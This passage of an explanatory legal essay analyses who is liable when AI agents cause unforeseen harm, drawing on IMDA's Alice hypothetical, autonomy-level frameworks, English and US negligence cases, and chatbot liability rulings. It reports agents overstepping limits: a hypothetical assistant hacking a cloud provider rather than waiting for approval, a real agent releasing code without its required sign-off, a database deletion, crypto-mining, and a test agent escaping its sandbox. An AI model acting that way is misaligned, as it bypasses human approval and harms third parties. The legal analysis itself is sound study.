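# Who is liable when an AI agent acts unforeseeably at an authorised level of autonomy

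## Who sets an AI agent's autonomy level, and who can be made to pay?

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that plans its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a database connection or a payment card. Its autonomy level, which people and companies set, is how much it may do before a human must approve or review its actions. When an agent causes harm that nobody predicted, the victim has to claim against a person or a company, because an agent owns nothing and is not a legal person. Possible defendants include the firm that trained the model, the firm that built the agent, the organisation or individual that deployed it, and any outside body that tested or certified it. Lawyers have mostly applied older rules on careless conduct, dangerous things, defective products and contracts.

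### Alice's midnight booking

In spring 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body for the digital sector, brought together more than twenty lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, to discuss these rules. The resulting discussion paper, IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), illustrates the difficulty with an invented case.

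Company Y offers a personal assistant agent that operates a computer by clicking, typing and scrolling. Y's terms of use permit everyday errands such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal activities. They also warn that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice gives the agent a link to a document with her name, phone number and credit card details, including a payment limit. A cloud provider, Z, hosts the document. With each new task, Alice tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step, such as making a purchase or opening sensitive data she has not already cleared, unless she has explicitly said otherwise.

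One day she tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. It hacks into Z's servers to get the details, despite Z's industry-standard security. The break-in causes Z further downtime and financial loss, and exposes other documents containing strangers' personal data. Some of those strangers later lose money to identity thieves.

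In its written reasoning, the text a model generates before it acts, the agent described the break-in as a high-impact step on which it would ordinarily have consulted Alice. It also noted that she was asleep and that the class might soon be full. Z and the strangers want compensation.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a way to describe how much freedom Alice gave the agent. It grades agents by the role that remains for the user, somewhat as engineers grade self-driving cars. The paper follows one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through five levels while the model, tools and computer stay the same.

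At level 1 the user is an *operator*. She plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. At level 2 she is a *collaborator*, who divides the work with the agent and can take over its part at any moment. At level 3 she is a *consultant*. The agent plans and carries out the project, asks her which literature to pursue and revises when she comments, but she may have no way to take over the work herself. At level 4 she is an *approver*. The agent contacts her only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past, such as a login page, or reaches a consequential action that needs her approval. At level 5 she is an *observer*, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

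Alice's standing instruction put her roughly in the approver's seat. At midnight the agent was running as though she were an observer.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy level is a design decision, separate from its capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one has high autonomy if it handles a narrow task unattended. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is roughly the range of things an agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has high autonomy and little agency.

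IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations that deploy agents, makes the same distinction, using the terms "autonomy" and "action-space". The distinction matters for liability because the two affect risk differently. IMDA lists the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that make a failure more severe, and autonomy among those that make a failure more likely. Alice's assistant could do almost anything a person can do with a browser, so its action-space was very wide whatever autonomy level she chose.

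The claim that autonomy is a design decision holds best where software enforces the decision. If a payment system refuses every transaction without a fingerprint, the user really is an approver, whatever the model outputs. Alice's rule was a sentence in a prompt, and it protected Z only as long as the model followed it. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. IMDA advises organisations to enforce approvals through system-level controls where possible, since agents may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only in their instructions. An agent's stated level of autonomy can therefore differ from the level at which it actually operates, and Alice's dispute arises from that difference.

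### Who sets the level

Feng and colleagues address developers, but in commercial products several parties help set an agent's autonomy level. The developer first chooses a default. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, originally required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them had apparently stopped approving each step and supervised the agent more loosely instead.

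By August 2026 Anthropic had changed the default itself. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an automatic classifier now checks each action on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, replacing the approval prompts. Customers who had set their own default kept it, and large business customers had to opt in for the time being. A programmer on the Team plan who never opened the settings would have approved each action herself in February, but by August a classifier would have been checking them for her. Only Anthropic would have decided on that change. Her employer could have prevented it by managing the settings, since Anthropic lets organisations disable the more permissive modes.

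OpenAI divides the choice along similar lines for its always-on personal agents, called "dots". OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that the company writes general rules for when a dot may act and adds a separate check before it does, while users can write their own Custom Rules. Dots became available by default in eligible enterprise workspaces on 18 November 2026, but employers could opt out through an administrator (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*). Users must approve each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan, though *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reported that OpenAI expects to let them delegate more over time.

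On business platforms the customer's own configuration matters more. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 prominent agents and found that most spanned several. On some enterprise platforms, people work at level 1 or 2 while setting up an agent, which then runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change, with no human involved in the task. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building such agents, requires approval of actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent "a joint product of the platform and the business user", neither of whom can fully see what the other contributed. They worked from public documents and did not test the agents, so their levels show what the products offer, which may differ from what customers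 switch on.

At the end of 2025, Perplexity's Comet browser ran at levels 4 to 5 and gave users little chance to step in once a task had begun, so they decided little beyond whether to use it. By contrast, Dayos, an enterprise automation company in Singapore, set its agent's autonomy as the deployer, separately for each type of IT request. According to IMDA, Dayos scored each type by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review it. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

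Anthropic's researchers conclude that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The products support this description, though a developer has an obvious interest in presenting autonomy as shared. The *authorising party* is the person or firm that set or accepted the autonomy level in a given use. It may be the developer, the deployer or the user, and leaving a default unchanged counts as accepting it.

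### The parties

The parties involved with an AI agent range from the maker of its model to the third party who suffers the harm. The table follows IMDA's list and adds the assurer.

| Party | What it does | What it controls | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Training, safety testing, built-in guardrails, stated limits on use | The firm behind the model Y uses |
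| Tooling provider | Supplies tools that agents call | How the tools work, who may use them and how often | The firm whose browser software executes the clicks |
| Platform provider | Runs a platform on which others build agents | Terms of use, choice of models and apps on offer | No one |
| System provider | Builds the agent and offers it to customers | Its standing instructions, tools, permissions and approval features | Company Y |
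| Deployer | Puts an agent to work for its own organisation | Choice of task, access to data, human oversight | No one |
| End user | Gives the agent tasks | Prompts, approvals, monitoring | Alice |
| Third party | Feels the effects | Very little | Z and the people whose data leaked |
| Assurer | Tests, audits or certifies an agent for others to rely on | Its own tests and what it states about the results | No one |

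"Developer" can mean either the firm that trains the model or the firm that builds the agent. Sometimes one company does both, but often the two are separate. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a few model developers supply many system providers. The line between deployer and user can also be unclear. IMDA's group briefly considered calling Alice a deployer, since she set the agent's goals and limits, but kept her as a user. The European Union's AI Act is consistent with that choice, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Few assurers yet certify autonomy levels as such, though Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may run.

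### Contract, negligence and strict liability

A victim who wants money from one of these parties needs a legal ground for the claim. A *contract* is an agreement that the courts will enforce, and it lets the parties settle in advance who will bear which loss. Ordinarily it binds and benefits only those who made it, a rule called privity. Y's term about responsibility for the agent therefore applies between Y and Alice, but not to the people whose data leaked. Contract terms also tend to favour the party with more bargaining power. Members of IMDA's group worried that every firm in the chain would disclaim responsibility and leave consumers with the whole burden, although Singapore, like some other jurisdictions, has statutes that limit such disclaimers.

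Strangers usually have to rely on *tort*, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Its most common form is *negligence*, liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claim has much the same parts in England, Singapore and the United States:

- *Duty*: the defendant owed this claimant a duty to take care, which in Singapore depends partly on how close and direct the relationship between them was.
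- *Breach*: the defendant did less than a reasonable person in its position would have done.
- *Causation*: that failure brought about the loss.
- *Remoteness*: the loss is not too far removed from the failure. Broadly, defendants answer only for types of harm that they could reasonably have foreseen, a test that agents put under some strain.

The claimant must prove all of this, and the size of the loss, against each defendant separately. If the defendants are a model developer, a tooling provider and a system provider, that may mean three technical investigations into the same night's events.

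Under *strict liability*, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a landowner whose reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine had to pay without proof of negligence. Some members of IMDA's group thought an agent that does something unexpected was a little like the escaping water, but others objected to treating agents as dangerous things at all. The claimant must still show that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm and, in a product claim, that the product had a safety defect.

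Under the law of *agency*, one person can authorise another to deal with outsiders on their behalf. This law does not apply straightforwardly to AI agents, because it assumes that both parties are legal persons.

### Three questions inside "blame"

People who ask who is to blame for what happened to Z may mean who did wrong, who must compensate Z, or who could have prevented the harm. IMDA lists accountability, compensation and deterrence as separate reasons for imposing liability, but is also concerned that heavy rules might hold back innovation. Under negligence, the wrongdoer and the payer are the same party. Strict liability can make a careful company pay, and so can an arrangement IMDA's group discussed, in which one designated company compensates the victims at once and later recovers shares from others in the chain.

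Asking who could have prevented the harm identifies the most parties. The model developer could have trained the model more thoroughly against illegal acts, Y could have built in a hard stop before any unusual action, Z could have bought better security than its industry expects, and Alice could have stayed up until midnight. That doesn't show that any of them did wrong, and few people would think Alice careless for going to bed. Model developers also have the most influence over how an agent behaves but see little of what customers do with it, while deployers and users know the task but cannot change the model.

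Knowing who the authorising party was helps with all three questions but doesn't settle them. Alice chose to be an approver, but Y had designed the controls of the product she was using, and another firm had trained the model. IMDA's group accepted that everyone in the story might have taken reasonable care and the break-in could still have happened. In that case nobody did wrong, and unless the law shifts the loss, it stays with Z and the strangers, who had the least control over the agent.

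## When does the law treat an agent's behaviour as unforeseeable?

Company Y, which built Alice's assistant, would probably answer a claim by arguing that nobody could have seen the break-in coming. In negligence that can be a complete answer, because the law expects people to guard only against dangers that a reasonable person would anticipate. Whether it works depends on what, precisely, had to be foreseeable. IMDA's discussion paper separates three possibilities:

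- *The risk of harm*: that the agent's actions might hurt someone at all. Courts consider this when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care.
- *The type of harm*: that the damage would be of a certain kind, such as physical injury or financial loss. Remoteness turns on this, so it limits what a claimant can recover.
- *The manner of harm*: the particular way in which the damage came about. Courts generally do not require anyone to have foreseen it.

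Agents mostly surprise people by how they cause harm. IMDA's working group discussed a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company might never have imagined the theft, but it would have known that a trading agent can lose money through bad trades. One view in the group was that financial loss was therefore a foreseeable type of harm, and only the method was unforeseen. That argument depends on a very broad definition of "type", since the money lost belongs to other users rather than to the company or its clients, as it would with bad trades.

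### The lamp and the lid

The leading authority on the manner in which harm occurs is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended during a tea break, under a tent and surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys aged eight and ten took a lamp to explore. The younger one knocked it into the hole, where it broke. Some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. Expert witnesses agreed that no one would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts dismissed his claim.

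The House of Lords reversed them. Lord Reid reasoned that the workmen were at fault for leaving the site, that the accident would not have happened if they had stayed, and that burns were a likely result of boys playing with paraffin lamps. He called the lamp "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way". Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and exploding too fine. If it mattered, a boy could recover if he spilled the lamp and set fire to his clothes, but not if it blew up in his face. Singapore's High Court affirmed the same rule in 2005.

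Lord Reid allowed one exception, where a "new and unexpected factor", rather than the defendant's fault, is the real cause of an accident. He took an example from an earlier case, in which a visitor spilled a tea urn over some children whom the manageress had not moved out of the way. If the ceiling had fallen and upset the urn instead, the owners of the premises would not have been liable merely because nobody had moved the children.

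The type of harm, by contrast, does have to be foreseeable. The Privy Council, the London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, settled this in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. The people responsible for the ship could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but they could not reasonably have known that it would burn on water, so they were not liable for the fire damage. Lord Simonds warned against judging foreseeability with hindsight.

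In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), decided nine months after *Hughes*, the Court of Appeal had to consider whether an accident was unforeseeable in type or only in manner. A factory hardened metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Centigrade. A workman accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos-cement lid into the liquid. No one was alarmed, and two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including an employee who had come to deliver a message. Later experiments showed that the asbestos-cement released water at temperatures above 500 degrees, so an eruption had been inevitable. Factories in England and the United States had used such lids for more than twenty years without anyone suspecting this.

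The employee's lawyer relied on *Hughes*. Everyone knew that a falling object could splash hot liquid on bystanders, and he argued that the eruption was a bigger splash. The court disagreed because it saw the chemical reaction as a new and unexpected factor, and the damage as different in kind from a splash.

Both claimants were burned in a way nobody had expected, yet only the boy won. Carelessness explains much of the difference. The Post Office workmen had already broken a duty by leaving the manhole open, and the strange explosion did not excuse them. The factory's workmen could have dropped the lid in deliberately without negligence, given what anyone knew at the time, so knocking it in by accident broke no duty to guard against an eruption. The two decisions are still hard to reconcile on the meaning of "type", since a court could easily have described both injuries as burns. The Privy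 Council doubted *Doughty* in 2004, according to the case summary *Doughty v Turner Ltd*.

How an accident happened can therefore still matter at an earlier stage, when a court asks whether the defendant was careless at all. The barrister Anirudh Mandagere (2026) notes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the way the software failed difficult to predict. Someone suing over an agent's surprising act does best to find a precaution that the defendant should have taken anyway. If Y should have tested whether its agent would break rules and did not, it is much less of an excuse that the rule the agent broke was an odd one.

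American courts pay more attention to the sequence of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that a US claim can fail on *proximate cause*, roughly the American counterpart of remoteness, if the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was unexpected, or the victim was outside the group whom the defendant put at foreseeable risk. Courts have still accepted some very unusual chains of events. In one railway case that Abungu cites, a collision derailed an engine and sent it around a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash, and the court held the injury foreseeable.

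The limit on who can claim may be the harder one for Alice's victims to overcome. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger's package to fall, and the fireworks inside exploded and injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because no one could have foreseen danger to someone standing where she was. Y might argue that it likewise owed no duty to people who had merely stored documents with the same cloud provider as one of its users.

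### Three descriptions of one night

Suppose Y was careless because it never tested whether its agent would take illegal steps to finish a task. IMDA's group thought such testing might be part of reasonable care. Y would then argue that the harm was too remote, and the result would depend on how the court described the harm.

The strangers' lawyers would describe the harm as data loss, meaning the escape of private data. An agent that reads documents in the cloud and handles credit card details can obviously leak data. On that description the strangers' losses were foreseeable, and the hacking has the same role as the exploding lamp. Z's claim for downtime is weaker, because an outage at the company hosting a document is not obviously a form of data loss.

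A judge might describe the agent's behaviour more narrowly, as *unauthorised access*. Y could have expected its agent to mishandle files that Alice had given it access to without expecting it to get into files that nobody had given it access to. Some members of IMDA's group found it arguable that hacking Z was "an abnormal and disproportionate escalation" from everyday errands. On this description, foreseeability depends on what someone in Y's position knew about agents when Y released the product, so the answer may differ between defendants and change over time.

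Y's lawyers would prefer to describe the harm as *hacking a cloud provider to book a class*. Y would win on that description, because hardly anyone would have foreseen it. But almost any accident looks unforeseeable if the description is detailed enough. This one includes the agent's method and reason in the harm, which the House of Lords refused to do in *Hughes*.

No formula settles how broadly to describe the harm. Abungu expects claimants to frame the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events, and cites other scholars who think different judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same AI accident. *Hughes* favours a broad description, but judges sometimes adopt a much narrower one, as in *Doughty*. "Unauthorised access" is an awkward label for the harm because it describes what the agent did, while remoteness concerns what the victims lost.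 English law may still require courts to consider the agent's act separately.

### The UKJT's test for autonomous acts

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. In July 2026 it published a Legal Statement on how the private law of England and Wales applies to unintended harm caused by AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains how the statement treats *intervening causes*, which are events that come between a defendant's conduct and the loss and may break the causal link.

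A knife manufacturer presumably knows that some buyers may stab people, but it is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. The UKJT's statement takes a similar view of AI misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse. When the AI itself acts autonomously, however, the statement considers developers, deployers or both "highly likely" to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and how much supervision someone exercised or should have exercised.

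Mandagere reports that this is based on an analogy with children, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the chain of causation, even when they act deliberately. In *Hughes*, the Post Office was still responsible even though the boys chose to pick up the lamp. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does alone.

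All three factors apply to Alice's case. The agent was capable of getting past industry-standard security, which someone testing the model might have discovered. Alice had told it to ask before sensitive steps, but only in a prompt. The task was due at midnight, when an ordinary user is likely to be asleep, so a firm offering such an agent could expect approval requests to go unanswered. IMDA's group heard of a similar real case. An agent had fixed a fault in a company's code and needed the head of engineering to authorise the change. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way to release the fix without his approval.

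The UKJT's test applies alongside the rule in *Hughes*, but it concerns the kind of *act* rather than the kind of *harm*. A claimant could show that leaked data was a foreseeable kind of harm and still lose if no one could have foreseen an agent breaking into a server. A defendant can therefore rely to some extent on the unforeseeable way the harm came about, which *Hughes* prevents it from doing at the remoteness stage. But because the test concerns the kind of act, courts should not require the exact episode to have been foreseeable.

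APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, raised this gap in its response to the draft statement, warning that people would be left without redress if a system's learning of new principles broke the chain of causation. Under the final version, model developers can still argue against liability. According to Freshfields, they are in most circumstances less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses of a general-purpose model than careless users or the makers of narrowly targeted applications. Y, which chose the agent's purpose and tools, is more exposed to liability than the firm whose model it used.

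The UKJT's statement does not bind courts, though Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will consider it and find it persuasive. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The statement is also a prediction about an untested area of law. According to the Law Gazette, the UKJT accepted that negligence law did not appear to have been applied to AI failures so far.

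### If everyone knows that agents are unpredictable

Some members of IMDA's group thought the surprise defence fails because agents are known to behave in *emergent* ways, meaning ways that nobody designed. Anyone who builds, deploys or uses an agent can therefore foresee that it will do something unforeseen, and might be taken to have accepted that risk. On this view, granting an agent more autonomy weakens the defence, because whoever grants it also accepts a greater chance of unintended behaviour. Y's warning in its terms of use that the agent might take unexpected actions would help the claimants here.

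According to the group's paper, foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless the risk were narrowed to a defined type of harm. The Court of Appeal explained why in *Doughty*. The trial judge had reasoned that everyone knew some substances explode in molten cyanide, so the factory had to take every possible precaution against dropping in anything that could explode, whether or not it knew the object was dangerous. Lord Justice Diplock replied that the factory could then use its furnace only at its peril, because however carefully it checked an object, an explosion would prove that it had not been careful enough. That would be strict liability under the name of negligence. Lord Justice Harman said that it made the factory an insurer of its workers' safety.

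The same objection applies to the general claim that agents are unpredictable. If that were enough to establish foreseeability, every harm an agent caused would be foreseeable, and the requirement would exclude nothing. Some people would welcome that result, but that is an argument for adopting strict liability openly. Negligence law cannot easily reach the same result by redefining foreseeability.

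The comparison with *Doughty* has limits, though, because the factory had no reason to suspect the lid, which had been used safely for twenty years. An agent with access to a browser, a payment card and a file store is closer to the paraffin lamp in *Hughes*, because people know that it can cause harm even if they cannot say how. The argument from unpredictability is most persuasive when a claimant ties it to a danger that the industry already recognised, such as agents getting round approval steps or taking data they were not meant to have. The claimant can then argue that the *manner* of the harm was bound to be surprising, which is no excuse under *Hughes*.

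### Abungu's argument from abstraction choices

Abungu reaches a similar result with a different argument. In his account, AI is opaque and autonomous because of engineers' *abstraction choices*, their decisions about what to specify and what to leave out, and not by nature, as is commonly assumed. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. Developers of AI models similarly specify a goal and let training find the way to reach it. They choose enormous neural networks over simpler, more understandable models because the large networks perform better. When they use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, they choose the reward and give up the ability to say how the model will handle every situation. He argues that it would be unfair to let them escape liability by invoking an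 unpredictability that they engineered.

He argues that more careful abstraction could significantly reduce unpredictability, against the objection that it comes from the technology itself. He does not think the companies' research into how models work shows otherwise, because developers treat that research as secondary to performance. It also does not help developers that the whole industry builds models this way, since American courts have often held that an industry's custom fell short of reasonable care.

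The argument gives good support for the claim that developers chose to take a risk, but less for any claim about which harms they should have foreseen, which is what foreseeability concerns. Developers may also face a starker choice than Abungu suggests. Nobody has a simple, readable model that could do what Alice's assistant does, so for many products the alternative to an opaque agent is no agent. Abungu accepts that the risks of abstraction are inseparable from its benefits. Taken far enough, the argument would make it a fault to build agents at all, which again comes close to strict liability.

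His actual proposal is more modest. It concerns the *duty* stage, where a judge decides whether the claim can go forward, and American states handle that stage in different ways:

| Approach to duty | Examples | Abungu's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Courts in effect presume that harm was foreseeable | Oregon | No change |
| Courts presume a duty, but policy reasons can displace it | Iowa, Nebraska | Allow this only in extraordinary cases, such as serious national security concerns |
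| Courts examine the particular facts before finding a duty | New York | Recognise a general category of foreseeable harm |

The proposed category covers any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction of an autonomous agent developed by the defendant. Abungu gives the example of a hospital scheduling agent that wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state that examines particular facts, the developer could argue that no one could have anticipated this precise error, and a judge might end the case before trial. Under the category, the family would only have to show a personal injury that resulted from a malfunction or misalignment. A jury would then decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether the death was close enough to the risk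 the developer had created.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a serious objection. They argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries is unreasonably burdensome and unlikely to make anyone more careful, because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that the duty serves other purposes, such as giving injured people access to a court.

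The proposal covers only claims under American law against developers for personal injury, not purely financial loss. It applies only to agents that carry out several steps by themselves or write and run their own code. It would not help Z or the identity theft victims, whose losses are financial. It also would not help someone suing a deployer that had set the autonomy level too high, although deployers make choices about unpredictability too. A California statute bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

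### What the published incidents do to a plea of surprise

Courts judge foreseeability by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. In *Doughty* the factory escaped liability because the experiments came after the accident. A factory that dropped the same kind of lid into the same kind of bath after the results were known would have had a much weaker defence. Published reports about AI agents can weaken later defendants' cases in the same way, and by the end of 2026 there were several.

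IMDA's paper cites an incident reported in April 2026 in which a coding agent, despite safeguards, deleted a company's production database, the live data its business runs on. It also cites an agent that began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* relays reports of a more serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent undergoing cybersecurity tests had escaped its controlled environment and reached the internet. The agent then compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing its assigned objective.

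The agent that released a code fix while the head of engineering was off work is another such case. IMDA's group took it to show that guardrails may not fully solve the problem in practice, especially as new behaviours emerge.

These reports make some of the three descriptions of Alice's case more foreseeable than others. After the database deletion, a company that gives an agent write access to live data can hardly call *data loss* unforeseeable. The Hugging Face incident is the strongest evidence that *unauthorised access* is foreseeable, because an agent broke into an outside company's systems to complete a task. The code-fix case shows that an agent may also get round an approval step in ordinary office work. None of the reports makes it foreseeable that an agent would hack a cloud provider to book a class, but after *Hughes* a claimant should not have to show that.

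Foreseeability depends heavily on timing. If Alice's agent had broken into Z in the spring of 2026, before the July disclosure, Y could have argued with some force that a personal assistant turning to hacking was unlike anything the industry had seen. By December that argument would be much harder to make, at least for a firm whose business is building agents.

Y could still argue that the Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence of how an assistant meant for restaurant bookings would behave, because the agent in that incident was being tested for its hacking ability, and a court might accept this. A few published failures also don't show how often such failures happen, and a reasonable firm may ignore a sufficiently remote possibility. Even if the danger was foreseeable, Y was not necessarily careless. It may have taken reasonable care if it knew that agents sometimes break into systems,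 tested for this and enforced sensible limits in software.

The same incident may also put one defendant on notice but not another. OpenAI cannot plausibly deny knowledge of its own disclosure, and a court would probably expect system providers to follow such news. But IMDA's group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", who may never have heard of Hugging Face. At most, she had read a line in Y's terms warning that the agent might do something unexpected, without any detail about what to watch for.

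## Is the deployer liable for what its agent did on its own?

Nobody in Alice's story was a deployer. Suppose an events firm gives Y's assistant to its booking team and leaves it running overnight, and the agent breaks into Z's servers to finish a job. The firm chose the task, granted the access and decided how much the agent could do before a member of staff had to check, but it did not train the model or build the agent.

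Claims against such a firm differ depending on who brings them. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, separates liability to people who voluntarily rely on an agent from liability to outsiders. He contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in their care. Unlike the patient, the driver has some control over the risk. The strangers whose files leaked are like the patient, while the events firm is like the driver if the agent loses the firm's own money. A customer who asks a company's chatbot a question falls somewhere in between, because they chose to ask but did not choose to have software answer.

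### What a chatbot tells customers

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction after travelling. Another page of the site contradicted this, and the airline would not refund the difference. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won in 2024.

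Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity and that the airline was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). It found that Air Canada had failed in its duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, did not have to check one part of the site against another. He received $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

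The decision is a weaker precedent for AI agents than its fame suggests. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Sookman thinks it might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the system. Air Canada also does not seem to have relied on any disclaimer. Sookman adds that, according to a later article, the chatbot did not use AI. The case therefore applies a rule that courts had long applied to ordinary software. In 1972 an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had generated, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers tell it. That reasoning fits an AI agent badly, but the tribunal did not depend on it. It relied on the fact that Air Canada had offered the chatbot to customers as a source of information.

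The UKJT expects English courts to reach a similar result, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. It thinks a court will probably treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. The model's developer is unlikely to count as the speaker. A company that clearly labels the answers as AI-generated and unreviewed is less exposed, though it may still imply something about how well the tool works. Fraud is harder to establish because a person must have known the statements were false or not cared whether they were true, though that person need not have read the particular message.

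### Google's summaries in Munich

A label did not help Google in Germany. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I granted two publishing companies an interim injunction over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates in response to searches. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search for one publisher's name together with the German word for "fraud scheme" produced a summary saying the publisher was known for disreputable business practices. The summary also linked the publishers to other companies in ways that none of its cited sources did.

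The court held Google directly liable for the summary as its own content. German law ordinarily treats a search engine as an indirect participant, which has to act only once someone notifies it of an obvious infringement. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court refused Google this protection because the summary contained new assertions instead of listing other people's pages, and because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. Search engines are protected because the internet would be unusable without them, but the summaries are not essential in that way. The court also noted that the publishers would otherwise have no one to sue over claims that appeared only in the summary.

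Google argued that its AI label and links warned readers to check the summary. The court answered that a casual reader would take the summary as complete. The publishers were also third parties, and a warning to the person searching does little for the person the answer defames. English law may reach a similar result. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UKJT considers a business more likely to be liable for defamation if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public.

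The ruling is too limited to support Vetrugno's conclusion that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system says. It is a preliminary order to stop repeating certain statements and awards no damages. In June 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. Google was also both developer and deployer. The court's emphasis on sole control of the algorithms would apply less readily to the events firm, which can change its agent's tasks and permissions but not its model.

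### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Software can also bind its deployer to a contract. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned a chain of automated decisions on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked a related change to its own trading program, which could then no longer collect prices from other exchanges. The program normally placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market supplied, so few orders remained. On 19 April Quoine's exchange software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency Ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading company whose director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per Ether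 for when its software found too few orders to work from. The market rate was about 0.04. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times that rate, giving B2C2 about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 Ether.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*, under which a contract is void if one side was wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. Nobody at either company knew the trades were happening, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

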